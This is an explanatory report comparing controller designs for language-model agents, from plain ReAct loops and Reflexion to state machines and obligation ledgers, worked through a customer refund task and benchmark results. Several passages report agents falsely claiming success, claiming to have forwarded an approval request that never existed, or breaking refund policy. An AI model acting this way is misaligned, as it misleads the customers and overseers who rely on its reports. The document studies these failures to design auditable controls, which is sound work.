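# Controller designs for language-model agents: plain loops, reflection, skill libraries, state machines and obligation tracking compared

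## What a controller is, and one task for all the designs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an order database, a payment service or an email account, and calling it repeatedly as the task proceeds.

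The *controller* is the part of the software around the model that determines what input the model gets for each call, which actions are allowed and when the run ends. Designs range from a plain loop to systems that keep a formal record of unfinished work and check every action against it.

### From a model to an agent

The model requests tools, and an application runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle for Claude models. The application sends the model the user's message with a list of available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the operation, then sends back the original conversation, the model's request and the result. This repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

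*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds whatever has happened since. This running text of prompts, model outputs and tool results is the *transcript*, and the model rereads it at each step. Its length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text for one call. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, which engineers call compaction. A payment the agent made forty steps ago can therefore affect the model's next output only if the transcript still records it.

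### What the controller decides

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the whole arrangement as three procedures around a model. Let $s_t$ stand for everything the software holds at step $t$: the history, the files, any plan, the remaining budget. The system then repeats

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

until a stopping rule $T(s_t)$ switches from 0 to 1. $C$ builds the prompt $c_t$. The model $\pi$ responds with an action $a_t$, and the $\sim$ sign marks that response as a draw from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different actions on different days. $U$ runs the action, collects the result $o_t$ and updates the state.

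$C$ determines what enters the prompt, and $T$ determines when to stop. $U$ determines what may run and what the software stores afterwards. Much of the difference between controller designs is in $U$.

Deciding when to stop a run can be difficult. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the common exit conditions as a tool call, a certain structured output, an error or a maximum number of turns. In OpenAI's toolkit, a run also ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, even if the work is unfinished. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, describes a familiar result in which an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. De Macedo's remedy is to use ordinary code to check the model's claim against what actually happened.

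The word *harness* covers all the software around the model: controller, tools, memory and logs. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness under a fixed model moved the share of tasks solved on a single attempt by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its fit with the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han also ran the same coding agent twice with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same agent unchanged. All three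 studies compare whole harnesses, so none of these figures measures the effect of the controller alone.

### The designs

In the *ReAct loop* (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats until it stops. The transcript is its only record of the task. Builders often patch the loop with *ad-hoc heuristics*, rules for particular failures, such as a limit on retries or a check for repeated actions.

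In Reflexion, after a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the controller includes that note in the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, built to play the video game Minecraft, saves working programs as named skills and retrieves them for later tasks.

A *flat finite-state machine* is a fixed list of states, written in advance. The controller is in exactly one state at a time, and each state has its own permitted next steps. States do not contain other states, and the controller keeps no separate record of unfinished work.

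Controllers that track obligations do keep such a record. They store each piece of work the agent owes, update its status as evidence arrives, and, in the stricter versions, block any action the record rules out.

### Six terms, from a lending library

A library can illustrate the terms these designs share. A book's *state* is "on the shelf", "on loan" or "reserved". A *transition* is a move from one state to another, such as when a member borrows the book. A *guard* is a condition that must hold before the move, such as having a valid membership card. Borrowing creates an *obligation* to return the book, which stays open until the borrower returns the book, the library writes it off, or a renewal replaces the obligation with one that has a new due date. A *receipt* is the slip from the returns machine, not the borrower's word that the book was returned. The *ledger* is the library's list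 of loans and their current status.

*DART* (2026) defines a state-machine agent by a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a relation $\delta \subseteq S \times A \times S$ that lists every legal transition, a working memory and a recorded history. An action is legal in a state only if $\delta$ contains a triple that begins with that state and action. Each line of the history shows at least the current state, the action, the next state and the change in memory.

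A guard can be a numeric condition. The medical consultation system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) has nine states, and it normally cannot leave the symptom-collecting state until a completeness score reaches 0.6, or the diagnosis state until a confidence score reaches 0.7. Because the confidence score is an estimate, the guard can apply its threshold exactly and still let a bad diagnosis through.

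In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) track obligations by giving each step of a project one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step becomes "done" only when a valid receipt shows that it ran, regardless of what the model writes. An obligation is *typed* when its declared kind determines its fields, its possible statuses and what counts as fulfilling it. For example, a refund obligation might need an item, an amount and a destination account, and only a reference number from the payment service would close it. An *enforcement gate* is code between the model and its tools that rejects actions the recorded state does not permit.

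Ledgers matter more as agents run for longer. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list permissions, audit trails and ledgers of open commitments among the records that can shape or authorize an agent's later actions. Research in the 435 works they coded focused more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing them.

### The refund task

This report compares all the designs on one task. A customer writes to an online shop asking to return two items from the same order, $140 headphones and a $45 kettle. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, get a supervisor's approval for any refund above $100, issue the two refunds and email a confirmation.

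The agent verifies the customer, finds the order and asks a supervisor to approve the headphone refund. OpenAI documents a built-in approval step for such cases, in which the run waits until a person accepts or rejects the tool call. The supervisor approves, the agent refunds $140, and the payment service returns a reference number. Then the customer decides to keep the kettle, which cancels the second refund. A few messages later, the customer says the $140 for the headphones should be going back to the same card. The agent should confirm the existing refund, pay nothing more and send an email that covers only the headphones, because the customer isn't asking for another payment.

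Zhang and colleagues sort violations in assigned work into six types, and all six have a counterpart in the refund task.

| Error | What the agent does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Paying twice | Refunds the headphones again when the customer mentions them | Re-execution |
| Paying the cancelled item | Refunds the kettle after the customer has decided to keep it | Superseded |
| Paying before approval | Refunds the headphones before the supervisor has answered | Premature |
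| Forgetting the confirmation | Ends the run without sending the email | Omission |
| Paying for the wrong thing | Refunds a third item that the customer never raised | Unrequested |
| Refusing a genuine repeat | Declines a new payment after the first one bounced and the customer asked for another | Refused redo |

The last row changes the story slightly, so that the payment goes through. It belongs in the list because a controller that blocks any second payment would prevent the first error but cause this one.

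Paying twice, paying the cancelled item, paying before approval and forgetting the confirmation are all *state-decidable failures*, meaning that an accurate record of what has happened and what is open is enough to recognise them, without interpreting anyone's words. Blocking payments can prevent the first three, but to prevent a missing confirmation email the controller has to prompt the model or keep the run open. The record is accurate only if the customer's messages are read correctly. The *matcher*, often a further model call, decides which recorded step a free-text request refers to. If it takes the remark about the headphones as an order to pay again, the controller will authorize the second $140 even if the ledger works correctly.

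Tests of support agents show similar failures. In a dialogue from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid for a tablet with a gift card wants the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy forbids this, but the agent offers the refund anyway. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a large refund that requires approval from Finance, but no approval exists. One wrong reply is to claim that the agent passed the request on. Receipts are meant for this last case, in which an agent reports an action it did not take.

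### Five questions for an auditor

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. To compare controllers, this report treats a run as auditable to the extent that an auditor can answer five questions from its records.

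1. What happened? The record should show which tools ran, in what order, with what inputs and results. A log that shows a call to the payment service but omits the amount falls short.
2. Why did it happen? An auditor wants the message, approval or rule that led to the $140 payment. The model's own written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.
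3. Was it permitted? The auditor should be able to check the payment against the approval rule from the record alone.
4. What is still owed? If the run stopped early, the record should show that the confirmation email is outstanding and that the kettle refund is not.
5. Can someone replay it? Models don't reliably repeat themselves, so the runtime in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every model and tool response and serves the saved copies during replay. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates this sort of controlled replay from a live rerun, which calls the tools again. A live rerun of the refund task would send the customer another $140.

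The list borrows from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Responsibility and protection against tampering depend heavily on how a company assigns authority and stores its logs, and the same controller can be used with good or bad arrangements for both. Outstanding work and replay depend more directly on what the controller records. *Auditable Agents* also points out that a check against a rule can come out as "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". This applies to permission checks in every design. If the log doesn't store approvals, its other entries can't show whether the $140 payment was approved.

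Judging an agent's work requires the record of its steps, not just the conversation the customer sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk whose payment tool issues refunds whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, word for word. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of those runs and none of 100 correct runs.

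### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on controllers comes from designers' own benchmark tests, formal specifications and proofs, controlled experiments, surveys of source code and audits of finished runs, which answer different questions. A designer's test usually compares a complete new system with an older one or a bare model. According to *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), this comparison "measures product uplift, not mechanism". If a shop adds a ledger to its refund agent, rewrites the prompt in the same week and sees double payments fall, either change could be the cause. Such effects are hard to separate because controller code tends to mix prompts, tool connections, retry logic and assumptions about the benchmark, as Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*. A seemingly small edit can therefore also alter how tools run or when the agent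 stops. An experiment that changes only the controller keeps the model, tools, tasks and budget fixed. The simplest version is an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else the same. Even then, the result holds only for the configuration tested, since a ledger that helps a model that often loses track of earlier steps may do nothing for one that rarely does.

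## ReAct: the plain loop and what tests of it found

ReAct is the simplest of the controllers compared here, and many later designs try to fix its weaknesses. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ReAct* to combine chain-of-thought prompting with action-only agents. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers but can't look anything up. An action-only agent can search or click but writes no reasoning between actions.

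### The loop, step by step

At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The context $c_t$ is everything that has happened so far, in other words the transcript:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Normally $a_t$ must come from $A$, the set of actions the environment accepts, such as a search or a payment. ReAct enlarges that set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$ is called a *thought*. It extends the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, which the model reads before choosing its next action, but it does not change the environment or produce an observation.

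```
context = instructions + worked examples + task
repeat until the step limit:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output is a thought: continue
    if output is "finish": return the answer
    observation = run(output)
    append observation to context
```

In question answering, the model strictly alternates between thoughts and actions. In longer tasks, it decides when to write a thought. For their main tests, Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Each example showed how a person solved a similar task, with the person's thoughts written between the actions.

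The controller does very little in the three procedures $C$, $U$ and $T$. $C$ passes on the whole transcript, $U$ runs any action the environment can parse, and $T$ mostly leaves the model to decide when to finish. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, identify this as a weakness, because the model that does the task also authorises its own actions and certifies that the work is complete.

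### The refund task in the loop

A correct run of the refund task could look like this, with the customer's messages arriving as observations.

| Step | Thought | Action | Added to the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity comes first | Verify the customer | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | | Look up the order | Headphones $140, kettle $45 |
| 3 | $140 is above the limit | Ask the supervisor | Approved |
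| 4 | The payment can go ahead | Refund $140 | Reference number, then a message that the customer will keep the kettle |
| 5 | The kettle refund is off | Acknowledge the change | A message that the $140 should be going back to the same card |
| 6 | That refund has already gone through | Confirm the existing refund | Message delivered |
| 7 | Only the email is left | Email about the headphones | Email sent |
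| 8 | Nothing is outstanding | Finish | |

The state of the task exists only in the last column and in the thoughts, and no field has the value "approved" or "cancelled". To avoid paying twice at step 6, the model has to connect the customer's remark with a reference number from two steps earlier. In a longer conversation, compaction may already have removed that number. If the model writes that the customer wants $140 and requests another refund, the controller runs the refund because it has nothing to check the request against. It would also run a refund requested before step 3 and accept "finish" at step 6 with no email sent.

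### The original tests

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Two of their four benchmarks tested knowledge. In HotpotQA, the agent answered questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER it marked claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.

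| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority of 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems at the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

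On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than asking the model directly for the answer. Combining ReAct with other methods worked better but needed an extra rule for switching between them. But after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful transcripts, the smaller PaLM models did best on HotpotQA with ReAct.

Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs for each of ReAct and chain of thought. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 29% were correct answers that did not match the expected wording. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures. The reasoning errors included a pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and never left the loop. They suspected the cause was their decoding method, which always chose the most likely next word.

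The evidence for ReAct was stronger on tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, with typical instructions such as "put a clean bar of soap on a countertop". The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and sees what is in a place only when it gets there, so it has to search, remember where it has looked and keep track of what it is carrying. The benchmark has six types of task and 134 test games. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Designers of later controllers also used ALFWorld.

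ReAct solved 71% of the games with the best of six prompts, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. The best action-only prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each task type, reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, ReAct bought an item meeting every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, compared with 30.1% for action-only prompting and 59.6% for expert humans.

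These results are from 2022, and current models would score far higher on most such tests. They show that thoughts helped the same model act over many steps, but not why.

### What makes the thoughts useful

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed one feature of the worked examples at a time and reran ALFWorld on four newer models. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

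| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by an uninformative stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

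The three GPT models did much better when all the thoughts came first than when they were interleaved with the actions. How closely the examples resembled the task mattered most. When both examples came from another task type, every model's success rate fell to nearly zero, although the available actions were the same. In a further test on GPT-3.5 Instruct, success fell from 52% to 9% when an example showed how to place one object but the task required placing two.

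Verma and colleagues also conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Their figures support this less well, since Claude 3 Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30.0% with the stock phrase. Every version kept the cycle of acting and observing, so the study tests the prompt more than the controller. Agents now typically rely on tool documentation with at most a few sample calls, as *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes. These agents don't copy their behaviour from two complete transcripts, so a badly matched pair is less of a risk for them.

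*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) stresses the importance of what the agent writes in its thoughts. It measured how widely a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, spread its probability over possible next actions in ALFWorld. The average entropy was 1.23 without a thought and 0.30 with one, so a thought commits the model strongly to one action, which helps only when the thought is right. In one game, the agent had to find a soap bar. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet again, although it had already seen that there was no soap bar there. It repeated this until it failed. Even GPT-4o failed with thoughts in some games it had won without them.

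ReflAct keeps ReAct's loop but prompts the model to describe its current situation in relation to the goal before each action, instead of reasoning about the next move. With GPT-4o, the success rate on ALFWorld was 76.1% without thoughts, 85.1% with ReAct and 93.3% with ReflAct. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were, in the same order, 21.6%, 29.1% and 60.5%.

An ablation on the Llama model compared reflecting with merely restating the situation or goal. Having the model state its current situation gave 28.4% on ALFWorld, one game fewer than ReAct. Stating only the goal gave 20.9%, and stating both gave 29.9%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, stating the situation cut success from 27.5% to 13.3%, while ReflAct raised it to 33.2%. In the refund task, restating would be writing "approved, paid, kettle cancelled", while reflecting would be writing that the headphones are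 paid for and the kettle is cancelled, so only the email remains. The ablation covered only the weakest model, though, and on the larger 70B Llama, ReflAct's lead over ReAct on ALFWorld was just 2.3 points. ReflAct also still relies on the model's own description of what it has done, so if the model writes that it has sent the email when it hasn't, the controller can't correct it.

### Plans dropped and calls repeated

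Agents built on newer models still lose track of long tasks. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, ran ReAct agents on simulated IT incidents, where the agent has to trace a fault through logs, metrics and configuration changes. Agents built on o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases. In some runs the agent didn't revise its plan when new evidence came in. In others it lost track of earlier steps as the transcript grew, or settled on a cause too soon and skipped the remaining checks.

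About 12% of the tool calls by another model, GPT-OSS-120B, were repeats. Nearly all of these were failed calls that the agent issued again without fixing the error. A run can still succeed despite repetition. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of its successful runs as well as its failed ones.

Agents often don't follow a plan placed in their prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then passed it to an ordinary ReAct loop. On ALFWorld, the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agents carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. With Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld, the share fell from 36.5% for plans of four or five steps to 9.5% for six or seven. These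 percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. The automatic checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other no better.

Having the plan in the prompt also made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44.0% of ALFWorld games without a plan, 48.0% with one, and 84.0% when code split the task into subgoals and dispatched them in order. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates for the same three set-ups were 38.4%, 36.0% and 44.2%, so dispatching subgoals from code helped much less there.

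ALFWorld scores mean little when compared across studies, because prompts, examples and step budgets differ. The 44.0% is below the 85.1% that GPT-4o, an older model, scored with ReAct in the ReflAct tests, but above the 23.3% that GPT-4 scored in tests by Verma and colleagues.

Jha and colleagues compared instructions with code more directly. Their controller decides in code which part of the IT system to examine next and stores the findings, while the model only judges one part at a time. With this controller, GPT-5.1 identified 88.6% of the root causes in at least two of three runs per incident, compared with 11.4% for ReAct. They then wrote the same procedure into the ReAct agent's prompt. The share of root causes found at least once rose from 22.9% to 40.0%, but the share found in at least two runs fell to 2.9%. The coded version also gave the model a small, selected set of evidence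 at each step, so its advantage can't be attributed to the order of work alone.

### Ad-hoc heuristics

The step limit is the oldest fix for the loop. Yao and colleagues stopped runs after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because more steps brought no improvement. A limit also guards against runaway cost. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 endless-loop failures, all on paths without a strong bound. But a step limit applies whether or not the task is finished. If it stops the refund agent after the payment but before the email, the email stays unsent and there is no record that it is due.

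Repeated-action checks catch loops sooner than step limits do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical design. The controller turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. Repetition triggers a warning, and if the agent then makes the same call again, the controller pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. The builders added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist, a loop that their step limits caught too late.

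Repeated steps are hard to define. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as looping only if the call, its arguments and the result all match an earlier step, so checking on the supervisor's approval is not a loop once the answer changes. Two checks that both return "pending" would still count as a loop, even though waiting is the right thing to do. Repetition tends to accompany failure. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports tests in which an agent repeated itself in 44 of 134 ALFWorld games and lost 30 of those. A rule that ended every repetitive run might have prevented some of the 14 wins.

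Such a rule works poorly for payments. If it acts only on the third identical call, the second $140 payment goes through. If it acts on the second, it also refuses a legitimate repeat payment. In both cases, a duplicate with different text in the "reason" field would get a new fingerprint and pass. The rule compares calls but doesn't check whether the shop owes the customer money.

A reminder leaves the next step up to the model. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for genetics pipelines, a message telling the model to summarise its results ended repeated calls in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two reached the call limit. Yang and colleagues tested reminders in 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. When a reminder correctly flagged an unproductive sequence, the agent made a real change of course between 61.6% and 90.9% of the time. Short reminders had the highest overall response rate. However, the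 agents fixed about as many bugs with reminders as they did without any help.

Changing an agent's next action is evidently easier than getting it to the right result, and a badly timed reminder can hinder it. In a pilot for the same study, an agent found that a testing package was missing. Without reminders, it installed the package. With generic prompts to reconsider its errors, it first tried to write alternative code and returned to the installation only after more failures.

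Standing instructions are a weaker form of reminder. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that developers had left for coding agents against the agents' commits. Average compliance was 59.8%, and for most instructions, agents either always complied or never did.

To-do lists and plans in the prompt address forgetting. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, under eight variations of a plan. A standard plan raised the number of issues resolved, and repeating it periodically reduced violations and improved success. A poor plan was worse than no plan. In the refund task, a list that included "send confirmation" would make the model less likely to forget the email. However, the model ticks off the items itself, so a ticked item doesn't prove that the email was sent.

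### The case for the plain loop

The main argument for ReAct is that developers have to write very little. A programmer who builds a state machine for refunds must foresee that a customer might change their mind and provide a path for it. In the ReAct loop, the change is just another message, and a capable model can act on it immediately. Yao and colleagues used the same design for encyclopedia questions, household chores and shopping, changing only the available actions and the examples. The agent's written thoughts make the transcript easy for a person to follow, and Yao and colleagues showed that a person could redirect the agent partway through a run by editing one of them.

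Thinking at every step can also work better than planning only at the start. Kim and colleagues tested an agent that planned once and then acted without further thoughts. With GPT-4o, it scored 85.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as ReAct's 85.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B on ScienceWorld, it scored 14.7%, about half of ReAct's 27.5%, because the smaller model struggled to remember and follow its initial plan.

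Stronger models need less help from the controller, at least as benchmarks measure it. DeReAct adds one model that can block actions before they run and another that can block the agent from finishing. On GAIA (a set of research questions) and SWE-bench Verified, this raised single-attempt success by 6.5 to 7.0 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B and by 4.2 to 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Opus 4.5, the plain loop did about as well as DeReAct.

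However, some of the plain loop's successes were guesses. Vohra and colleagues examined GAIA attempts that failed after DeReAct rejected an answer from Opus. The plain loop got 15.6% of the matching attempts right, but only a fifth of those correct answers rested on evidence the agent had gathered. A benchmark scores a lucky guess as correct, but if a shop's agent correctly guesses that a supervisor approved a refund, the shop still has no approval on file.

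## Reflexion and Voyager: keeping lessons and skills from earlier attempts

A ReAct loop begins every run with the same prompt, whatever happened in earlier runs, so an agent that refunded one customer twice on Monday can make the same mistake with another on Tuesday. Two designs from 2023 add memory between attempts. Reflexion stores written lessons, and Voyager stores working programs. Both still run a loop and mainly change what the controller puts in the prompt.

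### How Reflexion works

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into three roles, and the same language model can fill all of them. The *actor* attempts the task, for instance as a ReAct loop. The *evaluator* scores the attempt. The *self-reflection model* reads the attempt, its score and any earlier lessons, then writes a new lesson.

```
lessons = []
repeat:
    reset the environment
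    transcript = actor(task, lessons)
    score = evaluator(transcript)
    if score is a pass, or no attempts are left: stop
    lesson = reflect(transcript, score, lessons)
    lessons = the last Ω of (lessons + lesson)
```

The limit Ω is usually between one and three, so that the prompt fits in the context window. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the score to adjust the model's weights. Reflexion changes only the lessons, leaving the weights and the part of the controller that runs actions fixed.

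The evaluator depends on the task. For HotpotQA questions, it compares the answer with the stored correct one. For programming problems, the model writes up to six tests, and the controller runs them. In ALFWorld, the simulator signals when a chore is complete. A hand-written rule also ends an attempt once the agent takes more than 30 actions, or repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times.

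In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. This diagnosis was doubtful, since the successful attempt also took the mug first. Knowing the lamp's location probably helped more, and the location was still correct only because the simulator had returned every object to its original place.

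### Results and ablations

With GPT-3 as the actor, Reflexion solved 130 of ALFWorld's 134 games within 12 attempts per game. A ReAct agent that could also retry, but kept no lessons, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. These totals count a game as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they aren't comparable with the single-attempt scores in the ReAct tests. The ReAct agent often failed because it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflexion eliminated nearly all of these failures.

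The other results, all with GPT-4, were more mixed. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, which Shinn and colleagues also translated into Rust.

| Test | GPT-4 without Reflexion (%) | With Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, searching with ReAct | 39 | 51 |
| HotpotQA, relevant passages supplied | 68 | 80 |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
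| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The loss on MBPP in Python came from bad tests. Programs that passed all the tests the model had written were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Each such pass ended the run with a faulty program, so the model could not write a lesson about the failure.

An ablation on the 50 Rust problems measured the effects of tests and lessons separately. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no lessons, and 68% with both. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell whether a program already worked and kept editing correct ones. Each eight-point gap is four problems, so the ranking is suggestive at best. A second ablation, on HotpotQA, compared giving the model a written lesson with showing it its last transcript, and accuracy was eight points higher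 with the lesson.

Reflexion made no difference for a weak model, StarChat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it. It also failed on WebShop, a simulated store. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts at each because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. They concluded that the task needed more varied exploration than Reflexion could produce. An ALFWorld agent can see which actions are available, but a WebShop agent whose search returns the wrong products has to think of a different search, and a note that the last one failed helps little.

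### The success signal and the chance to retry

In all the successful tests, a simulator's signal, a stored answer or the output of running code gave the controller evidence of failure beyond the model's own assessment. Failed attempts also did no lasting harm, because the controller could reset the environment and start again.

A refund agent has neither advantage. If it pays the $140 twice, the payment service returns two valid reference numbers and no error. Unless the customer complains or the shop checks its accounts, the evaluator will pass the run and the model will write no lesson. If the shop does notice, it can't reset the order because the second $140 has already left, so a retry would start from an order with two refunds on it.

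The lesson can therefore help only with the next customer, and the ALFWorld experiment did not measure that kind of benefit. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) classifies the experiment as adaptation within a task, which it separates from transfer between tasks. Later designers have adapted Reflexion to a single run or combined it with a state machine, and later sections cover the results.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

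If no success signal is available, a builder might ask the model to check its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this *intrinsic self-correction*, in which the model reviews and revises its answer without outside information. They had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. In one version they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, and in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA without search.

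| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Revised, stopping at the correct answer (%) | Revised twice with no outside signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

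Some of the gain in the middle column is automatic. A loop that stops at every correct answer can change only wrong ones, so the score can't fall, and even a random second guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. Every score fell when the loop had no signal that an answer was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse.

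Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on correct answers. The criticism fits its HotpotQA results but not its programming results, where the agent used tests it had written itself. The Rust ablation, in which accuracy fell from 60% to 52% without tests, supports their conclusion.

They also object that self-correction takes several model calls but is usually compared with a method that takes one. They tested a related method, in which copies of a model debate each other, and it scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. This objection applies less to Reflexion's ALFWorld test, since the ReAct agent could retry too.

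Researchers have since disputed this conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two attempts to get around the problem: CRITIC, which checks answers with outside tools, and SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself over several turns. *AhaPro* (November 2026) still lists unaided self-correction as unreliable, but notes that models correct reasoning better when told where the error is. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including ones trained to reason.

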